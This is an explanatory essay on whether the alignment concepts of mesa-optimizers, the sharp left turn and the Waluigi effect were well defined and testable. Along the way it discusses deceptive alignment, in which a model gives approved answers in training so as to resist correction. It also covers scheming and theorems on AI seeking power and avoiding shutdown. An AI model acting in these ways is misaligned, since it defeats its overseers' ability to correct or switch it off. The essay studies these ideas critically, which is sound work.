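# The sharp left turn, the Waluigi effect and mesa-optimizers: alignment concepts that were hard to define and test

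## What operationalizing a concept means, and the three concepts in question

The mesa-optimizer, the sharp left turn and the Waluigi effect are concepts from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Each describes a way a system could turn out badly even though its training seemed to go well. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on some objective, possibly one its makers never chose. The sharp left turn is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities extend far beyond the situations it was trained on but its good conduct does not. The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a chatbot to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. The terms date from 2019, 2022 and 2023 respectively. The first two grew out of an analogy with human evolution, and the third out of an analogy with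 fiction. Alignment researchers adopted the terms quickly but were much slower to agree on what would count as a case, if they agreed at all.

To operationalize a concept is to give a rule that would lead different people to classify cases the same way, and to state what observation would count against a claim that uses the concept. A concept can fall short of this because it lacks a definition that settles what it covers. It may also lack a measurement, which is a procedure anyone could follow to find out whether the thing is present or how much of it there is. Or claims that use the concept may lack a test, because the people making them would accept no result as a refutation.

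A concept can have one of these shortcomings without the others. Newton defined absolute time as time that flows evenly without regard to anything external, but this definition gives no procedure for measuring it. Thermometers, by contrast, gave regular, repeatable readings before the kinetic theory of heat explained what they were measuring. A concept with both a definition and a measurement can still be part of a claim so hedged that no reading could refute it.

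### A strict demand and a looser one

The physicist Percy Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, put the demand for measurement in its strictest form. In his own experiments, he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his Harvard laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures.

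Bridgman's answer was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The length of a house is what someone gets by laying a measuring rod along it end over end and counting how many times it fits. Different operations define a different concept, so the distance to the moon, which astronomers get from the travel time of light, is strictly a different concept from the length of a house. Bridgman let the two share a name only because the procedures give the same result wherever both can be carried out. He concluded that Newton's absolute time is meaningless, which is a harsher verdict than saying it doesn't exist, because every way of timing an event compares it with something else. He also argued that concepts have no strict meaning in regions that experiment has not reached, so anyone who talks about such regions is extrapolating and should know how loosely. This bears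 on any prediction about machines nobody has built yet.

By the middle of the century most philosophers had turned against this position. If a procedure defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure measures the concept well. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected that physics would end up with endless separate concepts of length and temperature instead of the unified account physicists wanted. Edward Tolman, a psychologist who studied problem-solving in rats, operationalized hunger as time since the last feeding. By that definition, a rat that has run all day is exactly as hungry as one that has slept, provided both were last fed at the same time. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that equating meaning with operations went too far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more modest practice survived, in which researchers state which indicators they will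 treat as signs of a concept for now and expect to revise the list.

The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl provided a theory for this more modest habit in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They used the term "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that no single procedure adequately defines. A construct is defined instead by its "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Most of these laws may be only indirectly connected to observation, but some must involve observable things directly.

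They illustrated the method with an imaginary questionnaire, test X, whose author believes that it measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). X might just as well measure academic ambition, so the investigator looks at other correlations. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the drop in mental efficiency that painful electric shocks cause, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They show almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, though scores on an ambition test should correlate with both. No single figure defines anxiety here. The whole pattern supports the interpretation that X measures it, and the near-absence of correlations with class and vocational aims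 is as important to that interpretation as the correlations the investigator found.

This standard leaves room for new concepts to be vague. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a new construct has few connections, so its meaning is loose, and they described how a science can start from a vague notion and improve on it. The concept of temperature began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch (samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading), and by the time a theory of molecular motion explained why, nobody was judging thermometers by touch.

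The standard is also strict, at least on paper. Users of a construct must share substantially the same network. Suppose one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness, and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. When a prediction fails, the investigator may blame the test, the theory or the experiment, but anyone who alters the theory to fit the result has redefined the construct and needs a new body of data to support it. A construct whose predictions keep failing is too loosely defined to support any inference. Psychologists have cited these conditions more often than they have met them. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the recommendation, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

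The looser demand is fairer for concepts about AI, because hardly any concept in a young field would meet Bridgman's. But the looser demand still requires some connection to observation and a network that several people share, and the alignment concepts had trouble meeting these requirements.

### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training by gradient descent, a program scores the network's outputs, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. The programmers choose how outputs are scored and how training proceeds, but they do not write the algorithm that the finished network runs.

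Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in this way to predict text. They then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model further to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

A situation is out of distribution for a model when it is unlike the model's training data. Good performance in training does not show how the model will behave in such a situation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the toy example of an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In training, aiming for doors and aiming for red things get the same score. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may competently head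 for either.

Interpretability is the study of a trained network's weights and internal signals to find out what computation it carries out. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why alignment researchers want it. Two models can behave identically on all the training data, one because it pursues an objective and the other because it has a set of useful habits. Researchers can't tell them apart by observing their behavior in training, but the two may behave quite differently in new situations.

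### The three concepts and their analogies

Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimizer" in that 2019 paper for an optimizer one level below the training process, which they called the base optimizer. The name comes from a Greek prefix that they offered as the opposite of "meta". They illustrated the idea with human evolution. Natural selection in effect scores organisms on how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines that selection has favoured, but humans plan towards their own goals, and some decide to have no children. In this example, natural selection is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer, with an objective that differs from the one that shaped it. In a footnote, Hubinger and his co-authors call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but unlikely to survive intense scrutiny. They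 even wanted to retire an older term, "optimization daemon", because it had come from discussions of humans and evolution and sounded anthropomorphic. Others did not always repeat this caution. *Mesa-Optimization*, a reference entry for alignment researchers by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, states without qualification that humans are mesa-optimizers of natural selection. In April 2022, the blog Astral Codex Ten introduced the idea to general readers in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, which also starts its explanation from evolution.

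Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had also supported the 2019 paper, introduced the sharp left turn in a 2022 essay titled *A central AI alignment problem*. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, the essay developed a point that his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had made in *AGI Ruin*. The argument again draws on evolution, but this time it concerns timing. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both habits served reproduction well enough. They could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans eventually could, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar when an AI's abilities begin to carry over to fields far from its training, such as physics or bioengineering. He thinks the obedience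 its developers had observed until then will turn out to be shallow and will fail to carry over. Within weeks, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, dated 12 July 2022, he used the concept to assess current research proposals and explain why he thought the field was neglecting this problem.

The Waluigi effect is named after a character in Nintendo's Mario games, the lanky rival of the hero's brother Luigi. Twitter users were already using the phrase in February 2023 as they tried to explain the hostile outbursts of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, preserves some of their posts. One gives the alternative name "enantiodromia", the psychiatrist Carl Jung's word for a thing turning into its opposite. Another describes a one-sided psyche or narrative calling up an opposing "shadow". In early March, Nardo (2023)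 set out the idea at length in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place. The post opens with a quotation from Jung, and its main analogy is with storytelling. Stories give heroes opposites, so a reader who has met the kindly dog-lovers of *101 Dalmatians* can partly predict Cruella de Vil. Nardo argues that because a language model trains on an enormous number of stories, describing a polite and honest assistant to it also goes most of the way towards describing a rude and deceitful one.

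The three concepts initially lacked different things. The mesa-optimizer had a fairly careful definition, based on what happens inside a network, but no measurement, because in 2019 nobody could inspect a large network closely enough to apply the definition.

The sharp left turn lacked a clear test, and Soares anticipated that objection. In a footnote he said in advance that he would not count it against his view if language models answered moral questions as well as they answered other questions. He admitted that people had already seen most of the early evidence he expected. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without such a turn. But he only hoped to recognise those thresholds when he saw them, so another person could not apply the test. The concept's meaning was also unsettled. *Sharp Left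 Turn*, a sympathetic later review, describes encounters with many people in the field who had read the essay but missed its account of why alignment should break. They thought it was simply observing that abilities generalize further than good conduct.

The Waluigi effect looks the most testable, since it contains a comparison. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* quotes a version in which training a model to satisfy a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. Presumably this means easier than before the training, which one could try to measure. But the definition varied. The February tweet concerned RLHF in particular, while the LessWrong wiki's entry, *Waluigi Effect*, requires only that a user can easily prompt a model to switch to a diametrically opposite personality. As with the two psychologists and aggressiveness, the result depends on the definition. A chatbot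 that had always been easy to flip, and that training had made somewhat harder to flip, would be an example under the wiki's definition and a counterexample under the quoted one.

The concepts can be judged in three ways. They may have sustained confusion, because people who meant different things by the same word could argue for years without finding out. They may have misdirected effort by drawing researchers towards dangers that an analogy made vivid and away from problems they could study. Or they may have been based on sound intuitions that researchers needed better tools to test, just as people could feel warmth before they had thermometers to measure it. Different judgements may apply to different concepts, so a conclusion about the Waluigi effect can't be assumed to apply to the mesa-optimizer, and more than one judgement may apply to the same concept.

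## The view that these concepts sustained confusion

Critics who think these concepts kept researchers confused mostly blame the names. They argue that a word such as "optimizer" makes people feel they have learned something about a system when they have only labelled it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this complaint in a 2024 essay, *Dreams of AI alignment*. He based his argument on long extracts from a memo that the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote for other AI researchers almost fifty years earlier.

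### McDermott's renaming test

Programmers choose names for the parts of a program, and the English meanings of those names don't affect how it runs. Naming a part after its purpose is good practice when people already know how to do the task. But McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, pointed out that if a researcher trying to write the first program that understands language calls its main loop UNDERSTAND, he has assumed what he set out to show, and he "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. He could also choose a name that describes the mechanics, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Readers would then know that his theory equates understanding with finding intersections in a network, and they could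 decide whether they believed it.

Another of McDermott's examples concerns a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a label HAPPINESS to a label STATE-OF-MIND. The program contains nothing else about either concept, so if the second label is renamed G1073, all that remains is a link from HAPPINESS to G1073. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky retold this example approvingly in *Truly Part of You*, so the community Turner was criticizing already knew the test. Turner admitted that he had read a similar warning by Yudkowsky and made the same mistakes anyway.

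McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics". In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a later appreciation of McDermott's memo, Ireson-Paine wrote that McDermott confessed to all three of the bad habits he ridiculed in it, including this one. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extended the complaint to the names of tests. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading or question answering, and newspapers then report that computers read better than people.

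A bad name can stop misleading people once they learn what it refers to. A wiki entry on the *General Problem Solver*, an early AI program, quotes McDermott's remark that its name had caused "needless excitement and distraction". He thought its makers should have called it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher. But he observed that by 1976 "GPS" had become a colourless term for a rather stupid program that solved puzzles.

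That remedy was harder to apply to the alignment concepts. McDermott's researcher had written the loop himself and could describe what it did. Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network runs, so a critic who rejects the word "optimizer" usually has no accurate mechanical description to replace it with.

### Turner's charge

Turner listed more than twenty suspect terms, among them "agents", "optimization pressure" and "mesa objective". He gave his fullest explanation for "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training program uses to decide how to change the weights, but the everyday word suggests something the model wants. The sentence "reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize reward" describes how engineers set up the training, but it sounds like a prediction about what the finished model will try to get. Turner preferred "reinforcement", which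 he thought imperfect but less misleading. One commenter replied that most of these words came from mainstream AI research, and that alignment researchers were at fault only for accepting them uncritically. That doesn't apply to "mesa-objective", which alignment researchers coined.

In a footnote, Turner said he found it odd that people say they worry about "goal-directed optimizers", aren't sure what these are, and will therefore work on becoming less confused about them. A commenter compared this to marking a dragon on a blank map, admitting to never having seen one, and then listing its likely subspecies. Another commenter didn't find it odd to be both worried and confused. Alignment researchers had taken the idea of a goal-directed optimizer from academic work such as decision theory, which economists have used for decades and which still has open problems.

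Turner then renamed this way of thinking "worldview-421" and distinguished two claims that he thought people conflated. The first, which he believed, is that people will eventually have AI systems that act on their own to complete certain tasks. The second is that real systems will have the specific internal structure that older alignment theory assumed, out of all the structures they could have. He didn't believe this claim, though he thought the theory depended on it. Someone who hears "AIs will be goal-directed optimizers" can accept the sentence because the first claim is plausible, then reason as if they had accepted the second.

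### One argument with and without the word

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) gives a shortened version of the argument critics have in mind. It describes a mesa-optimizer as a learned optimizer with its own objective, and almost immediately adds that misaligned mesa-optimizers may use deception to resist corrective training. The table lists the steps the survey leaves to the reader, then restates each one for a network called N without the words "optimizer" and "objective".

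| The step in the usual words | The step without them | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Training optimizes the network. | A program changes N's weights in ways that raise its score. | Yes. This is how gradient descent works. |
| The trained network is itself an optimizer. | N scores well on its training examples. | Only as a statement about scores. They don't show how N computes its answers. |
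| An optimizer has an objective, possibly the wrong one. | N may do something competent but unintended in an unfamiliar situation. | As a claim about behavior, yes. It doesn't show that N contains a goal. |
| It plans far ahead to reach its objective. | N works out the distant effects of its outputs and chooses among them accordingly. | No. Nothing in the earlier steps supports it. |
| It deceives its trainers so that they won't correct it. | N gives approved answers in training because this will help to bring about something later. | No. It needs the previous step, and N must also register that it is in training. |

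A defender of the 2019 paper could fairly object to the second row, since that paper defined an optimizer by internal search, not by good performance. If N searches for options that score well on some objective, then it has an objective by definition, and the third step follows. But the second step is then a claim about N's internals, which good scores can't establish. The word "optimizer" makes it easy to accept that claim because N performs well, and then to reason as though someone had found the search.

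Finding that a model searches wouldn't be enough for the fourth step either. A chess program searches through moves and scores the positions they lead to, but it has no plans for after the game. The 2019 paper made this distinction by separately requiring, for deception, that the model's objective extend beyond the current round of training. The argument got weaker as others shortened it and dropped conditions. *AI Deception* later restores some of them, saying that deceptive alignment also takes enough intelligence and "situational awareness", meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Yet it also says that goal misgeneralization "provides an agent with a misaligned motive". Goal misgeneralization means that a model keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend, like the maze agent that heads for red things instead of doors. An observer sees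 where the agent goes, and calling the cause a motive adds an explanation that the observer has not checked.

A "no" in the table means the earlier steps give no reason to believe that step. The step may still be true, and an experiment could support it directly.

The other two names also add assumptions. One commenter on Turner's essay complained that people had learned of the sharp left turn mainly through metaphor and cryptic sayings. The word "sharp" adds the claim that skills and good conduct will diverge suddenly, which needs its own argument. "Waluigi" suggests that a second character is already inside the model, waiting to emerge, though the measurable version of the claim doesn't require one.

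### What Turner's critics replied

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, agreed with much of this. He accepted that the terms are suggestive and that people who never translate them into what actually happens in training will run into trouble. He thought they did little harm to people with enough technical experience, much as "GPS" had stopped exciting anyone by 1976. But he rejected Turner's claim in the essay that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to subtle word games. Showing that a word misleads is not much evidence that the argument containing it fails. Greenblatt thought many arguments for AI risk were poor, but he blamed sloppy reasoning and bad predictions. Turner replied that he did believe the claim about word games, but had only mentioned it and had not written the essay to support it.

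Turner and Greenblatt then tried the renaming test on a real case, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that ordinary training methods could lead to AI systems taking over. Turner said that without the word "reward" it becomes harder to justify singling out particular guesses about which long-term goals a model will pursue. Greenblatt replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and said that the argument held up just as well, because Cotra had considered a range of things that a model might learn to pursue. Their different results count against using the test to settle disputes, but it did make clearer that they disagreed about what training instils in a model, which experiments can address.

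Another commenter wanted critics to challenge arguments rather than vocabulary. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, and he didn't want to add a disclaimer each time that he wasn't imagining a mind that anticipates things. If a loose word has produced a bad inference, he said, a critic should be able to unpack the word and show where the reasoning goes wrong, and until then should assume that the speaker isn't confused. Turner replied that he generally does wait. He had concluded that people were confused only after noticing their words, talking with them, and repeatedly finding mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words' misleading connotations. He recommended the long replacement phrases mainly for private thinking. He also worried about new researchers, because the language was bound to mislead some of them, and said that he had lost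 time to it himself.

This reply strengthens his case, because errors that match a word's connotations are better evidence than a dislike of the word. But Turner himself decided what counted as an error, and he already disagreed with many of these people about AI risk.

A third critic said that only a handful of people understand the arguments for AI risk well enough to avoid these traps. He still denied that the field had failed, because a field's success depends much more on its best performers than on its average member. He added that pointing out many weak reasoners can unfairly discredit the few careful ones. When Greenblatt said that the relevant people already agreed that suggestive terms were dangerous, Turner replied that some of them had probably invented those terms and kept using them. If Turner is right, the confusion extends to some of the people this defence relies on.

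Some commenters questioned the proposed remedy, more precise language, more than the claim that these concepts caused confusion. One said that most people who try to define a term like "optimization pressure" will produce a definition that doesn't match how they use it, even when the intuition behind it is sound. He would instead ask for a typical example and test the argument against it. If someone says that unbounded optimization leads to taking over the world, the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and a sceptic can then ask why anything like current AI would "want" shoes in that way. Another commenter warned that precise substitutes can hide ignorance. Replacing "agent" with "trained by reinforcement learning" gives a clear rule for sorting cases, but it may sort them by a property that nobody was asking about.

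### The complaint in 2025 and 2026

More recent critics have focused on the term "scheming", which researchers use for AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. People readily attribute beliefs and desires to animals and machines that act somewhat like people, and researchers already worried about rogue AI may also read too much into ambiguous behavior. The paper does not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. Bender (2026) goes much further, arguing that "artificial intelligence" itself has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that scientists who use the term draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

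*Trilemma* (2026), a paper on how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, directly defends the use of human-like vocabulary. The objection it addresses is that researchers observe a behavior, give it a psychological name, and then treat the name as proof of the mental state. The paper argues that such words help with prediction, because an observer who attributes a goal to an agent after watching the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than one who doesn't. It makes no claim about mental states, and it concedes that an agent's written reasoning fluctuates so much that it is often hard to say whether the agent held a particular belief.

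This is a good defense of using "goal" for the kind of behavior researchers have observed, because the word is then useful in a way that the label G0034 would not be. It gives much less support to the later steps in the table, which concern what a system would do in circumstances unlike any researchers have observed.

### Telling confusion from loose wording

If the terms are merely loose, people will disagree about borderline cases but reach the same conclusions once someone spells out the facts, whereas confusing terms will change those conclusions. One could test this by giving two similar groups of readers the same argument, using "mesa-optimizer" for one group and a plain description of what researchers know about the network for the other, and asking how likely they think deception is. Much higher estimates from the first group would suggest that readers were responding to the word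 rather than to evidence. Similar estimates would count against Turner. Another sign of confusion would be two researchers who agree on every known fact about a model but argue about whether it is a mesa-optimizer, believing that they disagree about the model itself.

The only evidence in the discussion of Turner's essay is testimony. One participant, who posted as "mesaoptimizer", wrote that he had made this kind of mistake dozens of times and no longer endorsed the term he had named himself after. Another agreed that much discussion of AI risk was confused, and put "optimizer" and "mesa optimization" among the worst terms, but said he saw the confusion mostly in very junior people and much less among senior researchers and those who had worked a lot with real models. He blamed recruitment, in which newcomers with little technical background explain the field to even newer people and have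 time for little more than analogies and suggestive words. These accounts give good reason to believe that the vocabulary confused some people, especially beginners. The evidence about experienced researchers is much weaker, because Turner and his critics report conflicting impressions of them.

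## The view that they misdirected research effort

A clearly defined concept can still waste researchers' time. If everybody agreed on how to recognise a mesa-optimizer but no training method ever produced one, people who spent years looking for one would have worked on the wrong thing. A muddled question can also lead people to build tools that turn out to be useful for something else. Whether these concepts misdirected effort therefore depends on what people worked on because of them, what came of it, and what they would have done instead.

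Turner thinks that suggestive words led people, himself included, into bad work. In the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment*, he estimated that he had "probably wasted about 3,000 hours" on word games, about a year and a half of full-time work. He gave no breakdown, and he made the estimate after turning against many of the ideas he had been working with. Another commenter blamed much of early alignment research's slow progress on how much the word "optimization" leaves unexplained. Soares, by contrast, thinks that too few people worked on the problem he called the sharp left turn.

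### Soares's review of other people's plans

In his July 2022 essay, Soares went through about a dozen approaches and asked whether each one, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal after its abilities had spread far beyond its training.

One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to make an AI keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, through a sharp left turn. Truth is much harder to specify than diamond, so he thought the proposal assumed that the hardest part of the problem was already solved.

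Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first had learned, so that trainers could spot bad intentions early and correct them. Soares objected that the first system might gain its new abilities from something other than gradient descent, much as humans accumulated technology through culture rather than genes, and that trainers might then have no quick way to correct it. He also objected that it might develop concepts the second system could not interpret, just when the reports mattered most.

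Soares made some exceptions. He endorsed interpretability and thought it was getting the effort it deserved, although he wanted it to have more ambitious goals. He also credited John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions", the idea that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to understand even an alien mind's concepts. He doubted the idea but thought it would solve a large part of the problem if it were right. He was slightly surprised by how many approaches had some bearing on the problem, but still concluded that most of the field, "weighted by person-hours", was working on something else, and predicted "death by problem not assailed".

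Soares does not count person-hours in the essay. Most of its dialogues are with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warns that he is probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways. His judgement also depends on the sharp left turn being real. When an imagined opponent suggests that each training step makes an AI a little more capable and a little better behaved, Soares answers that this assumes the problem away. The opponent could reply that Soares is assuming most of the new abilities will come from somewhere other than training. Someone who doubts that assumption may think the plans he criticizes aren't missing anything.

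Soares and Turner might disagree about whether the same hours of research were misdirected. Soares counted attempts to clear up confusions about minds and optimization among the few promising kinds of work, but Turner found such attempts odd.

### The search for a search process

The 2019 paper defined a mesa-optimizer by its internal search, which suggested a research programme. Researchers could try to find the part of a network that does the searching and read off its goal. They might even replace that goal while leaving the network's abilities intact, which they called retargeting the search. NicholasKees and janus, then working at the AI safety laboratory Conjecture, explained in *Searching for Search* (2022) why the goal might be separable. A general-purpose search procedure has to take its goal as an input, as a route-finding program takes a destination, rather than have one goal built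 into every step.

They also saw reasons for doubt. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before it produces an output. Its layers also don't share weights. If a search procedure needed to evaluate options at several layers, the network would have to learn the evaluation separately for each one, which makes a single search module less likely.

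They couldn't say exactly what they were looking for. An image classifier narrows an enormous range of possible pictures down to one label, but that didn't seem to be the kind of optimization people were worried about. Someone planning a long trip may start by deciding that they need to get to an airport, without listing any complete routes. A researcher looking for a list of candidate routes would miss this kind of search. The two wrote that when they asked whether a system was doing search, they realised that "we don't really understand the question".

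Another post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, questioned whether neural networks learn to search internally at all. Evolution has to fit the instructions for building a brain into a small genome, which favours compact solutions. A neural network's weights have room for many separate heuristics, so training may put less pressure on it to replace them with a search procedure. Wentworth answered with two arguments for expecting search anyway.

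*Trying to isolate objectives* describes one researcher's earlier attempt to find an objective experimentally. The researcher trained a small network on one reward and then on another. Because the network already understood its environment, the further training should mainly have changed its objective, and the changes in its weights should have shown where that objective was. Subtracting those changes from the original network should have made it inclined to avoid the second reward. The subtraction damaged the network, and after some retraining to repair it, the network showed no such inclination.

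This failure revealed little about whether the network had an objective, because the test relied on the assumptions that reversing a change in the weights would reverse the goal and that training had not also altered the network's habits. The researcher wrote the section on what an objective is several weeks after running the experiments, and admitted that it should have come first. In a comment, Turner doubted that agents learn a single objective, but he applauded the attempt to turn talk of "mesa objectives" into predictions that could fail.

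*High-level interpretability* (2023) reported more successful experiments, on networks that move a mouse through a maze. The researchers used probes, small networks trained to recover a particular fact from a larger network's internal signals. They predicted that a network trained to reach cheese would represent the cheese's location in its middle and later layers. Probes did recover the location better from this network than from one that heads for the top-right corner or one with random weights. In mazes that also contained a red gem, the cheese-seeking network seemed to carry about as much information about the gem as the random network did.

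The predictions held, but they didn't identify an objective. The researchers had no way to locate the mechanism that chose the mouse's moves. The network might have represented the cheese's location as part of a goal or only as information about the maze, and they conceded that their theory couldn't distinguish the two. They had also claimed that probe scores measure the total information a layer contains about an object, but a commenter pointed out that this is wrong. No layer can contain more total information about the cheese than the original image does.

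Other people trained small transformers to solve mazes in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a project in the research programme AI Safety Camp. According to *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, a participant's summary, that cohort ran from March to June 2023. A proposal to continue the work, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, still asked whether internal search and goal representations "exist at all".

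Hudson (2024) was more pessimistic in *Searching for Searching for Search*, calling the programme "conceptually fraught to the point that it may not be worth pursuing". Hudson listed ten kinds of step that a search might involve, such as generating, comparing and eliminating options, but a definition that covered them all was too broad to help anyone identify search in a network. Hudson also thought that many kinds of search would have no consistent objective, so researchers might find the search and still not learn the model's goal. Looking for the individual steps seemed more practical to Hudson.

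None of this work produced a separate optimizer module with a goal that anyone could read or replace. This is weak evidence that the effort was misdirected, because the projects were small and the tools crude. Other researchers have since reported planning in networks trained on puzzles. Long searches also occur in other fields. Biologists, for example, spent decades looking for the chemical that one part of an embryo uses to organize the rest.

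The order in which people worked is a better reason for criticism. A reviewer of *Searching for Search* defended its long conceptual discussion because running experiments without one risks wasting resources, and the failed attempt to isolate an objective supports this. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where interpretability researchers publish their work, instead recommends starting with the smallest parts of a network, because people looking for a structure they expect can easily find "illusory supporting evidence" for it. Researchers following this approach would presumably have spent the same hours on small circuits, with no theory of optimizers to confirm.

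### Precise theorems about power

Turner's own earlier work suggests that precise definitions would not have been enough to prevent the waste. Several writers had argued that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, since power helps with most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), a paper by Turner and his co-authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, proved theorems about when this is true.

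The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an environment made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Turner defined the power of a state as the average reward that optimal policies can earn from there, across many randomly chosen reward assignments.

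He illustrated this in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* with an agent that can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It keeps whichever it picks forever. Each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). Waiting therefore gives the agent more power, because with two options still open it can expect a reward of 2/3 per step, compared with 1/2 if it takes the candy.

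Waiting is also the best choice more often, provided the agent cares mostly about the distant future. Each of the three endings is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of the possible reward assignments. In a larger model where being switched off is one of 100 endings, it would be best for only one assignment in 100. Turner also showed where the pattern fails. In one environment, with rewards drawn from a lopsided distribution, the option with less power is optimal about 91% of the time. His theorems therefore specify conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be optimal, whereas none of the three alignment concepts began with anything this exact.

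In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his explanation, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems describe policies that earn as much reward as possible. Trained networks may not be optimal, and, as Turner stressed in his complaint about the word "reward", they may not try to get reward at all. The share of reward assignments for which avoiding shutdown is optimal therefore doesn't show how many trained networks would resist being switched off. Turner expected his explanation to harm the intuitions of readers who didn't already understand this. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he criticized a similar treatment of reward in Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence*.

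While Turner was developing the theory, a critic raised a similar objection, telling him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided because they would be impossibly complex in any realistic environment. Turner replied that it made sense to start with a simplified model. He later called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also challenges the use of such theorems as evidence that AI threatens humanity's survival. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the theorems had a dense network of mathematical laws but were not connected to anything researchers could observe in a trained system.

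The effort may still have been worthwhile. Turner points out in his note that a follow-up paper moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically. Nobody can say whether he would have written it without proving the earlier theorems. He didn't say whether his 3,000 hours included the time he spent on those theorems.

### What someone would have to count

To test the charge, someone would need to know how many hours people spent on work that these concepts inspired, which projects the hours went to, what the projects produced, and what the same people would otherwise have done. Very little of this is known. Turner estimated his own hours from memory, the dates of the maze project are known, and a short series of posts documents the search for search. Nobody appears to have published a full account of the effort that went into any of the three concepts.

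Someone could make a partial count by listing the projects that cite the 2019 paper or Soares's essay as their motivation, asking the researchers how long each project took, and asking people who reject the concept whether they can use the results. Some of the results would probably be useful to them. For example, the cheese-seeking networks came from research on goal misgeneralization, and people can study how those networks behave without deciding whether they contain an optimizer.

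It would be harder to establish what people would otherwise have done. The best comparison might be with people who joined the same training programmes at the same time but chose other topics. If most of those who looked for search in maze-solving models would otherwise have done other interpretability work, they would have learned many of the same skills, and the loss would be smaller than the hours they spent.

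A count like this would test Turner's complaint better than Soares's. It could confirm that few people worked on the sharp left turn, but whether more should have depends on whether the turn is likely to happen.

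## The view that they held sound intuitions awaiting better tools

Defenders of the sharp left turn think there is an explanation behind the slogan. *Sharp Left Turn*, the review that said readers were missing this explanation, describes it as a sequence of events during training.

Suppose a network trained by reinforcement learning at first runs a loose collection of algorithms and rules of thumb that together roughly serve some set of goals. If a few of these are better than the rest at pursuing long-term results, they raise the score more, so training strengthens them and the whole network gradually comes to work more like they do. The change could also be abrupt, as in "grokking", when a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones after much more training. Either way, the network ends up closer to a single agent that pursues its goals consistently.

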